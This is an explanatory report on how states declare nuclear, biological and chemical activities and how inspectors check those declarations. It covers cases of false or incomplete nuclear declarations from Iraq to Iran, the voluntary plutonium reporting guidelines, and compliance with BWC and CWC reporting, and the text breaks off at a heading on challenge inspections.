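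A small quantities protocol relies heavily on what a state has said about itself, and the Additional Protocol exists to test such statements. If a state submits no declarations under the Additional Protocol, analysts have no list of its mines or factories to compare with satellite images. They also lose a check on other states, since a missing export report could be the only official record of another state's purchase. And because the IAEA considers whether a state has submitted its required declarations, a state with no reactors and no interest in weapons can remain without the broader conclusion simply because it hasn't filed them.

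A similar gap exists under the oldest small quantities protocols, which follow a 1974 text and do not require a state to send even an initial report on its nuclear material. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion, even about declared material, for states that keep this version. There were 15 such states in 2024.

Missing first declarations can explain only part of the backlog. Even if all 16 states that had never sent one were among the 62 without the broader conclusion in 2019, they would make up only about a quarter of that group. The other 46 evaluations were open for reasons such as late reports, unanswered questions and the time the work takes. The late reports may deserve more attention than the missing ones, because five of the 18 very late states had at least one facility under safeguards.

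Weak administration probably causes more of the failures to report than concealment does. About a quarter of the states with a small quantities protocol had no official who answered the IAEA's questions about safeguards. In 2019 the agency identified 19 states that had never sent a first declaration or an initial report on their nuclear material, worked out what was delaying each one and made a plan to help. By April 2020, one had sent its first declarations and another its initial report.

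## Nuclear declarations that proved false or incomplete

A few states have submitted declarations that left out work useful for making a nuclear bomb. Iraq, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Iran each gave the IAEA a formal declaration to check, and information that emerged later showed what was missing from it.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq declared three nuclear facilities, all at the Al Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. It also correctly declared its large stocks of uranium concentrate imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse them. Inspectors checked the declared material and found no diversion.

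Much of the secret work took place elsewhere on the Tuwaitha site. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how Iraqi scientists separated plutonium there from uranium they had secretly irradiated. The scientists also tested machines that enrich uranium with large magnets, which bend the paths of lighter and heavier atoms by different amounts. Some of this work took place next door to buildings the IAEA inspected, but inspectors normally had access only to agreed points inside the declared facilities. Away from Tuwaitha, Iraq had a uranium conversion plant, two magnetic enrichment plants, a centrifuge plant and a site for making the weapon itself. Several were still unfinished in 1991.

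Some of these omissions broke no rule. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from its own ore and fed it to the secret conversion plant, but its safeguards agreement did not require it to report concentrate of that purity. Iraq also had no firm duty to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore almost finish an enrichment plant it never meant to declare and still be in compliance.

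After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, but they still depended on intelligence from governments. Before the first team left Vienna, officials told it to look for centrifuges at a site called Al Tarmiya. The site did enrich uranium, but magnetically rather than with centrifuges. Later intelligence led the second team to hidden enrichment equipment and the sixth to a store of documents about the weapons programme.

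In the year before the war, several governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases for its centrifuges, but they did not tell the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been little use to inspectors because it did not identify a place in Iraq to visit.

The IAEA reported Iraq to the Security Council, the first time it had done so for a breach of a safeguards agreement. In 1992 its board also changed the rule on new plants to require states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

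### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. In its initial declaration, it officially acknowledged several facilities for the first time, including a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a large reprocessing plant. It told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, about an eightieth of a significant quantity. It said all of this plutonium came from reprocessing a few dozen damaged fuel elements in a single round.

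Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped the sealed cabinets in which staff had handled it. Chemists can tell from such samples when the plutonium was separated. Reprocessing removes the element americium, which then builds up again as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years. A year after separation there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years there are about 16. Plutonium from a single round of reprocessing should therefore all appear to be the same age, but the IAEA's analysis pointed to several rounds.

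The samples could show that North Korea had left something out of its declaration, but not how much. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed as much as a full load of fuel from the reactor in 1989 and reprocessed it. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Analyzing the waste would have helped the agency work out how much plutonium the plant had produced.

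North Korea refused access to the sites, saying that they were military and unconnected with reprocessing. IAEA director general Hans Blix then demanded a "special inspection", a rarely used power to go beyond the places open to routine inspection, and North Korea refused again. The IAEA's board gave the country three months to comply. North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead, and the board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

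The IAEA had fulfilled its role, but the Security Council could not make North Korea comply. Talks with the United States produced a deal that froze the Yongbyon facilities under IAEA supervision, but it later collapsed. In June 2025, UN News reported the director general's assessment that the Yongbyon reactor was probably still running and that reprocessing had probably resumed at the laboratory (UN News, 2025).

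### South Africa from 1991

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and concluded its safeguards agreement that September. It had already run uranium enrichment plants for years without IAEA safeguards. Its initial report listed its nuclear material but did not mention that it had once built nuclear weapons. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the country was arguably not obliged to mention them, provided it no longer had any weapons or undeclared material.

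Inspectors could not establish whether South Africa had declared everything just by counting the declared stock. They also had to work out from old production records how much enriched uranium the plants should have made. This is difficult because an enrichment plant produces a small amount of enriched uranium and a much larger amount of depleted waste. Suppose 100 tonnes of waste were recorded as containing 0.40% uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. If the true figure were 0.37%, the waste would contain 30 kg less uranium-235 than recorded, and the difference could have gone into undeclared product. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so an error this small could hide enough for a bomb.

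South Africa gave the inspectors unusual help, letting them go wherever they thought necessary and take environmental samples. They investigated two sites that suggested weapons work. One was a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, beneath a concrete pad that workers were using for vehicle maintenance. The other was an abandoned building for nuclear experiments, just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site.

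The IAEA pressed South Africa to explain the two places and some discrepancies in the country's inventory. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and it asked the agency to verify this. The IAEA added weapons specialists to its team and interviewed former managers and workers. It eventually found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. South Africa's openness made that finding much stronger, but the country made its fullest disclosure only after inspectors had found evidence that it needed to explain.

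### South Korea in 2004

South Korea had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1975. As late as March 2004, it told the IAEA that its research on laser enrichment used no nuclear material. Its accounts also listed a small experimental fuel assembly as discarded without ever having been in a reactor. Neither statement was true. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) sets out four kinds of unreported work:

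| Activity | When | Scale | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium oxide, enriched very slightly | An IAEA question based on published information |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | Fuel containing about 0.7 g of plutonium | Environmental samples |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | In part, IAEA checks after the first disclosure |
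| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of uranium, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% | South Korea's first declaration under the Additional Protocol |

South Korea's plutonium experiment took the longest to establish. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles that were possible evidence of plutonium separation in samples from the shielded rooms beside a research reactor in Seoul. Sampling in such rooms was new, so the agency was cautious. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not admit to any plutonium separation. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the first finding. South Korea's inventory for 31 May 1982 had listed the fuel assembly used in the experiment as being in the reactor, although scientists had dissolved it that April and May.

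South Korea disclosed the laser work on 23 August 2004, in its first declaration under the protocol. By then the IAEA had been asking about the laboratory for 20 months. South Korea refused visits in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but said they could take samples only after it had submitted its declaration. It therefore knew that inspectors would take samples whatever it declared, so the disclosure is not a clear case of a new reporting duty producing an honest report.

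The South Korean government may not have known that its declaration was false. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the research institute concealed the laser experiments from its ministry until late June 2004. South Korea said only the research institute's president had authorised them, although about 14 scientists took part. A government can make a false declaration in good faith if the people who do the work don't tell it what they did.

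The disclosure was also incomplete. South Korea described three laser enrichment experiments carried out in early 2000, but the IAEA counted at least ten related uranium experiments from 1993 to 2000. Inspectors then uncovered some work on uranium metal that the August declaration had omitted.

South Korea corrected its accounts, let inspectors interview scientists and gave them access to the dismantled equipment. The director general called the failures "a matter of serious concern", but the agency found no sign that the experiments had continued. The board closed its discussion in November 2004 with a statement from its chair and did not refer the case to the Security Council.

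Some critics thought this was too lenient. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had admitted to the same kinds of violation as Iran, and had enriched uranium to a level useful only for weapons, yet Iran faced an open-ended investigation. The complaint about consistency is reasonable, since both countries had broken their agreements for years. But the enriched uranium from South Korea's laser experiments contained less than a millionth of a significant quantity, while Iran was building an enrichment plant.

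### Iran from 2002 to the present

Iran had declared no enrichment plant when an exiled opposition group publicly identified a large secret site at Natanz in August 2002. The following February, Iran acknowledged that it was building enrichment plants there. Under the older reporting rule that Iran still followed, keeping secret a plant that did not yet contain nuclear material was not in itself a breach. However, Iran did breach its safeguards obligations by failing to report experiments with nuclear material.

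Iran has twice applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, from December 2003 to February 2006 and from 16 January 2016 to 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It first stopped when the IAEA's board referred its case to the Security Council. Near the end of the second period, inspectors used the protocol to visit Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, the three undeclared places where they found man-made uranium particles. Israel's prime minister had publicly named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear warehouse in 2018. Iran had cleared a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, so thoroughly that little was left to sample.

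In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. According to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), the agency also found that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. In comments circulated by the IAEA, Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage or another malicious act. That explanation is less plausible for uranium particles at three sites than it would be for particles at one.

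On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but the visit never took place because Israel began bombing Iran that day. By November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

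The IAEA's information about Iran's uranium is out of date. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. This highly enriched uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg, yet it can't say how much exists now or where it is. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

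The agency had begun to lose track of Iran's centrifuges much earlier. Iran ended inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed surveillance equipment in June 2022. If inspectors returned, they could count the centrifuges that Iran showed them, but they would have no continuous record to check the total against.

In September 2025 Iran agreed to terms for resuming inspections, but it terminated the agreement that November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. By mid-November inspections were taking place only at the Bushehr power station, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring under threat of attack but would resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

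*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The attacks explain why inspectors could not enter a damaged plant straight away, but they explain less well why Iran also kept inspectors from places the June 2025 strikes did not affect, such as the Tehran research reactor. Iran says that the threat remains and that information from inspections could leak to its enemies. Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* that, late in November, an Iranian member of parliament said colleagues had registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parliament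 had not passed them, but leaving would end Iran's legal duty to declare anything under the comprehensive agreement.

### What exposed each omission

| Case | The declaration itself | Inspectors' samples and checks | Intelligence and other outside information | The state's voluntary openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Revealed nothing | Confirmed the programme after the war | Led inspectors to sites, equipment and documents | Little |
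| North Korea | Gave a figure that inspectors could test | Showed several rounds of reprocessing | Identified two suspected waste stores | Ended when inspectors asked to see the stores |
| South Africa | Did not mention the weapons | Raised questions about two sites and the inventory | Many already suspected a weapons programme | Disclosed six dismantled weapons |
| South Korea | Revealed the laser enrichment | Revealed the plutonium and some uranium metal | Revealed the chemical enrichment | Wide access after August 2004 |
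| Iran | Did not mention the older programme | Found uranium at three undeclared places | Identified Natanz and Turquzabad | Access under the protocol until 2021 |

South Korea's laser enrichment is the only omission described here that a state first revealed in a required declaration, and South Korea made that declaration after inspectors had spent 20 months asking to see the laboratory. North Korea's false declaration was still useful, because it claimed only one round of reprocessing and evidence of several rounds could contradict that claim.

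Samples gave stronger proof than intelligence that something was wrong, but intelligence was more useful for showing inspectors where to look. Either could be weak on its own. The government that sent inspectors to Al Tarmiya had misidentified the technology, and the IAEA doubted the first particles it collected in Seoul. Samples worked best at or near declared sites, where inspectors already were. To collect the particles in Iran, inspectors needed access under the Additional Protocol to places Iran had never declared.

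South Africa and South Korea cleared up most of the questions about their past nuclear work because they opened their sites and let scientists talk. Both had already stopped that work, so they had less to lose than North Korea or Iran. Their cases don't show that requests for openness will work on a government that still wants what it is hiding.

### Cases that nobody has found

A list like this includes only the false declarations that someone exposed, so it can't show on its own how many there were in total. If five were exposed, there could have been only those five, or there could have been fifty, with 45 never detected.

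When two groups search independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose inspectors find four hidden programmes and intelligence services find six, with two on both lists. The inspectors have found a third of the services' six. If they also found a third of all programmes, there are about twelve in total. Eight are known, so about four remain hidden. The nuclear cases do not allow this calculation because the searches were not independent. Governments told inspectors where to look in Iraq, and American suspicions of North Korea drew attention to the waste stores.

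The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Intelligence services watch hostile states more closely than friendly ones, and Iraq's programme might have stayed hidden for years longer if the country had not lost a war. Particle tests can find traces of uranium and plutonium decades later, but they cannot detect that a centrifuge was run without uranium. Exposure can also take a long time, and a version of this list drawn up in 1996 would have omitted South Korea's 1982 plutonium experiment.

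A large weapons programme is harder to hide than a laboratory experiment because it needs imports, buildings and many people. The cases still hidden are therefore more likely to resemble South Korea's than Iraq's. This guess is reasonable, but it too is based on the cases that came to light.

The number of exposed violations is a poor measure of any reporting system. A system that has exposed none may have honest members or weak checks, and improving the checks may raise the number. Testing the checks on cases with known answers is more informative. For example, an organiser can send a laboratory samples with a known uranium content, mixed in with real ones, and count how often the laboratory gets them wrong. This test measures the laboratory's errors, but not how often inspectors fail to visit the right building.

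## Nuclear reports that no agreement requires

Iraq, North Korea and the other states in these cases were legally required to declare their nuclear material. Governments also report some nuclear trade and stocks that no safeguards agreement requires them to report. Three such arrangements date from 1974, 1993 and 1997. The first two mainly cover trade, and governments send the reports to the IAEA, which does not publish them. Under the third, governments publish their civil plutonium stocks every year, so outsiders can look for errors and gaps.

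### Notices of nuclear shipments

When a power station in a country without nuclear weapons imports fuel, its government has to report the import to the IAEA. In the early 1970s the agency could not count on a matching report if the exporter was one of the recognised nuclear powers, because they had no comprehensive safeguards agreements. In July 1974 the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States wrote to the agency offering to report their exports and imports of nuclear material. France made the same offer in 1984 and China in 1991, according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. The arrangement is usually called INFCIRC/207, after that document's number.

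The five states give at least ten days' notice before they export more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material for peaceful use in a state without nuclear weapons. This unit gives less weight to material that is further from being usable in a bomb. One effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium but 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel. The five also report imports above the same limit if the material was under IAEA safeguards in the exporting country.

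The IAEA can match these notices with importers' reports, as it does for other nuclear shipments. The five states later wrote parts of the arrangement into their safeguards agreements, as the IAEA notes in its glossary, so some of what they first offered voluntarily is now a legal duty.

### A reporting scheme without inspections

In January 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's staff proposed a much more ambitious system. As Rosenthal and colleagues describe it, states with comprehensive agreements would have reported all their trade in nuclear material, their production and stocks of uranium concentrate, and their trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors would have checked that imported equipment had reached the declared plant and that the operator was using it as declared.

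Most of the checking was dropped during a year of negotiation. France argued that reports on uranium concentrate might have prevented what happened in Iraq. But Russia, the United States and China doubted that the inspections would do much more than add costs, and Mexico objected to using a list of equipment that a small group of countries had drawn up. By 1993 the staff had dropped both the reports on production and the inspections of equipment. The IAEA could ask a state to explain an inconsistency, but it gained no new right to visit anywhere. China, Mexico and Algeria objected even to the name "universal reporting system", because it obscured that reporting was voluntary. The board replaced "system" with "scheme", and the arrangement is now called the Voluntary Reporting Scheme.

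The IAEA looks for mismatches in the reports, as it later did with declarations under the Additional Protocol. Krawec notes that a state can also use the scheme to report more often than required, for example monthly instead of yearly.

The IAEA does not seem to publish the number of participants. In 1993 its director general told the board that most major supplier states were willing to provide significant parts of the information. Without a list of members, an outsider can't tell whether a state that has sent no reports had nothing to report, dropped out or never joined.

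The scheme's most lasting product may be its list of equipment. In 1997 the negotiators of the Additional Protocol adopted that list to define which exports states with a protocol must report. Much of the scheme is therefore now compulsory for those states, and voluntary reports on equipment matter most when they come from states without a protocol.

### Nine governments publish their plutonium stocks

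In late 1997 Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States told the IAEA that they had adopted the plutonium guidelines, which are known as INFCIRC/549 and appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998). Eight of the nine promised to publish yearly figures for both unirradiated plutonium and spent fuel, but China promised only the figures for unirradiated plutonium.

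The form for unirradiated plutonium has four lines:

- separated plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants
- plutonium that a factory is turning into fuel or other products
- plutonium in finished but unused fuel, at reactors or elsewhere
- separated plutonium held anywhere else

Governments also state how much of the total belongs to foreign owners and how much they hold abroad. They list the previous year's figure beside each new one. They round to the nearest 100 kg, which is more than 12 significant quantities, so the figures can't reveal a small theft.

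Each government also decides when to include military plutonium in its figures. The guidelines cover this plutonium once a government has designated it as no longer needed for defence. Russia and China said they would report theirs only after transferring it to peaceful use.

The IAEA circulates the figures to its members, but the guidelines give it no role in checking them. In Japan, inspectors measure much of the same plutonium under the country's comprehensive safeguards agreement, but in Russia, outsiders have little evidence beyond the government's own figures.

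### Japan's missing 640 kg

Between 9 and 12 March 2011, workers loaded fresh fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into the third reactor at Japan's Genkai power station. The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident struck on 11 March, and the reactor never ran with that fuel. Workers removed the fuel two years later.

Under the guidelines, countries report the plutonium in unused fuel as unirradiated and include the plutonium in used fuel removed from a reactor in their estimate for spent fuel. Fuel in use inside a reactor appears in neither category. The Genkai fuel was inside a reactor but not in use, so Japan should have kept reporting it as unused. Instead, Japan left it out of its reports for 2011 and 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations*.

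Japan reported 959 kg of plutonium in fresh fuel at power stations, but the correct figure was about 1,600 kg. The omitted 640 kg amounts to 80 significant quantities.

Masafumi Takubo, a member of the panel of independent nuclear experts, reported the discrepancy on the nuclear information website Kakujoho. In the published table, the omission would have looked like fuel going into use as planned. To recognise the error, a reader also had to know that the reactor had not run.

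A classification mistake is a much better explanation than concealment. Japan had a separate legal duty to account for the fuel to the IAEA, and the panel's finding concerned only the public figures. Japan would also have gained little by hiding fuel that outsiders already knew about.

Japan's Atomic Energy Commission restored the 640 kg in its report for 2013, released in September 2014. Figures in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* show the stock inside Japan growing by 1,538 kg that year, but 640 kg of this was the correction. The real increase was about 900 kg, nearly all of it in fuel delivered to another power station.

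### When a report does not arrive

China's last report gave its civilian plutonium stock at the end of 2016 as 40.9 kg, about five significant quantities. In the September 2017 covering note, its diplomats called the reporting China's "commitment", according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). By 2 March 2026, China had submitted no reports for 2017 through 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*.

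The United States submitted no report for 2023. This gap did less harm, because its report for 2024 included some figures for 2023, among them a total of 49 tonnes. Late reports are not new. An IAEA circular shows that the United States did not send its figures for the end of 1997 until September 1999.

A report can also appear to be missing after a country has submitted it. In March 2025 the International Panel on Fissile Materials listed Britain's report for 2023 as not submitted, although Britain's nuclear regulator had already published the figures on its website. Britain had sent the report to the IAEA in September 2024, but the agency did not post it online until June 2025, according to an update in the panel's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023*. A similar delay could hardly explain why eight years of reports from China are missing.

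China broke a public promise when it stopped reporting, but it did not breach its safeguards agreement, and the guidelines provide no procedure for a state that stops. Outsiders lost their source and kept using the old figure. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, lists 0.04 tonnes of civil plutonium for China at the beginning of 2024, with a note that the number comes from the report for 2016. A reader who skips the note could easily mistake the number for a current estimate.

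The plutonium guidelines have still worked much better than a similar promise about highly enriched uranium. In 2017 more than 20 states pledged to reduce their civil stocks of highly enriched uranium and report on them regularly. By early 2025 only Norway and Australia, each holding less than 4 kg, had reported under that arrangement. Under the plutonium guidelines, eight of the nine governments reported for 2024, including those with the largest declared stocks.

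A state that reports every year can still leave something out. Germany has reported zero separated plutonium on its territory for five years in a row, but it does not report what it owns abroad, although the form has a line for it. The panel believes Germany owns less than a tonne abroad. India did not join the guidelines and reports nothing under them.

### How much of the plutonium is under safeguards

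The governments' reports for 2024 add up to about 379 tonnes of civil plutonium. The panel calculates that only about 146 tonnes, or 39%, were under international safeguards. These safeguards include inspections by the IAEA and by Euratom, the European nuclear authority. The owners of the rest have accepted various obligations not to use it for military purposes.

The table combines the panel's figures for the end of 2024 with the classification that Friess and colleagues used for the beginning of that year. Other owners account for the remaining three tonnes or so.

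| Owner | Declared civil plutonium (tonnes) | Under international safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 116.8 | None |
| France | 99.3 | All |
| Russia | 66.1 | None |
| United States | 49.4 | About 3 tonnes |
| Japan | 44.4 | All |

Much of the plutonium is outside safeguards because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections. They accept some under "voluntary offer agreements". One purpose of these agreements was to reassure countries without nuclear weapons, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Each nuclear power decides which civil facilities to list, and the IAEA can choose only from that list. The agreements were never meant to show that a nuclear power has stopped using plutonium for weapons.

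The state also keeps some control during and after an inspection. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, told operators that the government could conceal or exclude anything it considered sensitive during an IAEA visit, although operators had to make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data another way. A state may also withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusion about the five states for 2024 allows for such withdrawals and covers only the selected facilities.

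In 1997 Britain, France and the United States said they intended to place all their plutonium in peaceful activities under IAEA or, in the European cases, Euratom safeguards. Friess and colleagues classify only France's as fully under safeguards now. Britain has left Euratom. The American case is less clear, because the panel believes that most of the declared American plutonium is still in weapon components. The United States could argue that this plutonium has not yet entered peaceful activities, but then it is odd to include it in a report on civil stocks.

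### What outsiders gained from the reports

Anyone can use the figures to follow a country's stock over time. Griffiths (2003), then a British trade minister, reported that Britain held 90.8 tonnes of unirradiated plutonium at the end of 2002. By the end of 2024 it held 140.9 tonnes, including 24.1 tonnes belonging to foreign owners. France's own stock grew by about 4.4 tonnes in 2023 and another 3 tonnes in 2024, which suggests that France is separating plutonium faster than it uses it.

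Readers can also compare one government's figures with another's. Japan says it owns 21.7 tonnes of plutonium in Britain and 14.1 tonnes in France. Britain reports holding 24.1 tonnes for foreign owners and France 14.45 tonnes, so Japan's figures fit within both totals. If Japan had claimed 30 tonnes in Britain, at least one of the two governments would have been wrong. This check works only for plutonium that one country stores for another, so nobody outside Russia can use it to test the 66.1 tonnes that Russia reports owning.

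Governments can use the reports too. Under the guidelines, when a country plans to send separated plutonium abroad, the two governments are supposed to discuss the shipment in light of what the recipient has published about its stock. A recipient that already has far more plutonium than it can use should therefore expect questions.

The estimate for India suggests how much information outsiders would lose without the reports. Friess and colleagues put India's unsafeguarded civil plutonium at 9.9 tonnes, plus or minus 5.6 tonnes. The true figure could be anywhere between about 4 and 16 tonnes, a range of about 1,400 significant quantities. For Japan, they could use the declared figure of 44.5 tonnes. That figure may contain mistakes, but outsiders have already shown they can find such mistakes. If China builds up a large civil stock without reporting it, outsiders will have to estimate it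 much as they now estimate India's.

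## Declarations under the biological, chemical and strategic arms treaties

Outsiders could correct Japan's plutonium figures because Japan published them and someone read them closely. Three weapons treaties have taken very different approaches to checking declarations. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange yearly reports, but no inspectors verify them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit sites that states declare. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, each side could choose one of the other's missiles and count the warheads on it.

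### Biological weapons: reports without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectorate, and its text does not require members to declare their laboratories. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, and in 1991 they added more reporting forms. Members have a political but not a legal commitment to submit these reports. Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April.

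| Form | What the government reports |
|---|---|
| A | Laboratories with the highest level of containment, and biological defence programmes |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research |
| E | Relevant laws and regulations |
| F | Offensive and defensive biological programmes since 1946 |
| G | Factories that make human vaccines |

Members dropped form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. Most of the remaining forms cover things that a secret weapons programme might use, such as a high-containment laboratory or the fermenters in a vaccine factory, or might cause by accident, such as an outbreak that local doctors can't explain.

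In a typical year in the 1990s, only a few dozen governments sent a report. The share of members reporting stayed below half for more than three decades and had risen to a little over half by the early 2020s. A government with nothing new to report can say so by ticking a box, so a lack of material explains few of the missing reports.

The UN's disarmament office lists the states that have reported, but outsiders can read a report only if the state agrees, according to UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024). Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, name this restricted access as a weakness, along with low participation, doubts about accuracy and completeness, and a lack of analysis. An error like Japan's could go unnoticed in a biological report for years if few people can read the report and nobody has the job of comparing it with other evidence.

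### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty banning biological weapons and was one of three governments that held its official documents. In the early 1970s, at about the time it signed, it began to greatly expand its own biological weapons programme. Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

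In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but American officials suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In 1994 American and Russian scientists showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

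The Soviet Union took part in the yearly reports from the first exchange in 1987, but its reports did not reveal its offensive programme. No form asked about offensive work until 1991, when Form F added the question, so a government could hide a weapons programme without giving a false answer about it. Russia admitted to an offensive programme in its 1992 report, but the United States has long considered the account incomplete. Without inspectors, the two governments have had no agreed way to settle the matter.

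A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the council did not adopt Russia's proposal for an investigation.

Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Part of the difficulty was technical. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes. An inspector could therefore learn a company's secrets without learning whether anyone had broken the treaty. But Daley also blames politics, including disputes over export controls and biological defence.

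In 2022 the members set up a working group, which has been discussing the problem again since then. Its mandate includes compliance and verification and allows for legally binding measures, according to a text published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The chair circulated a draft in July 2025, according to CBW Events. Members disagree about whether more voluntary openness would help. CBW Events reports that some regard it as a distraction from formal verification, while others think it could test ideas for a later system. Both views have some merit. Voluntary visits could show which measurements are useful in a real laboratory, but the governments with the most to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

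### Chemical weapons: declarations and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, legally requires its 193 members to make declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them. It must then destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Eight states declared stocks totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023.

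The duty to declare continues after the first declaration. For example, the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* gives a 180-day deadline for declaring newly found weapons.

The convention also has to cover ordinary industry. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics, and thiodiglycol can be used to make both ink and mustard gas. States therefore report each year on plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, and on large plants that make other organic chemicals. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to routine inspection. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government called for the OPCW to return to 241 industry inspections a year. Even at that rate, inspectors would reach only about one site in 20 each year, although they visit the riskier ones more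 often.

The table shows how many states sent their yearly declarations on past activities. The figures come from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025) and *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

| Year covered | States that reported on time | Of these, with nothing to declare | States that had reported a year after the deadline |
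|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76 | 8 | 102 |
| 2024 | 76 | 7 | 101 |
| 2025 | 72 | 6 | Not yet known |

Dividing these totals by 193 would make compliance look much worse than it is, because a state with no relevant industry does not have to send a yearly declaration. For 2024, 90 states with something to declare eventually did so, 69 of them on time. Of the 21 that were late, seven missed the deadline by no more than eight days, and Kuwait missed it by almost a year. The main difficulty is with states that sent nothing, because the count doesn't distinguish those with no chemical industry from those that failed to report one.

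### Challenge inspections

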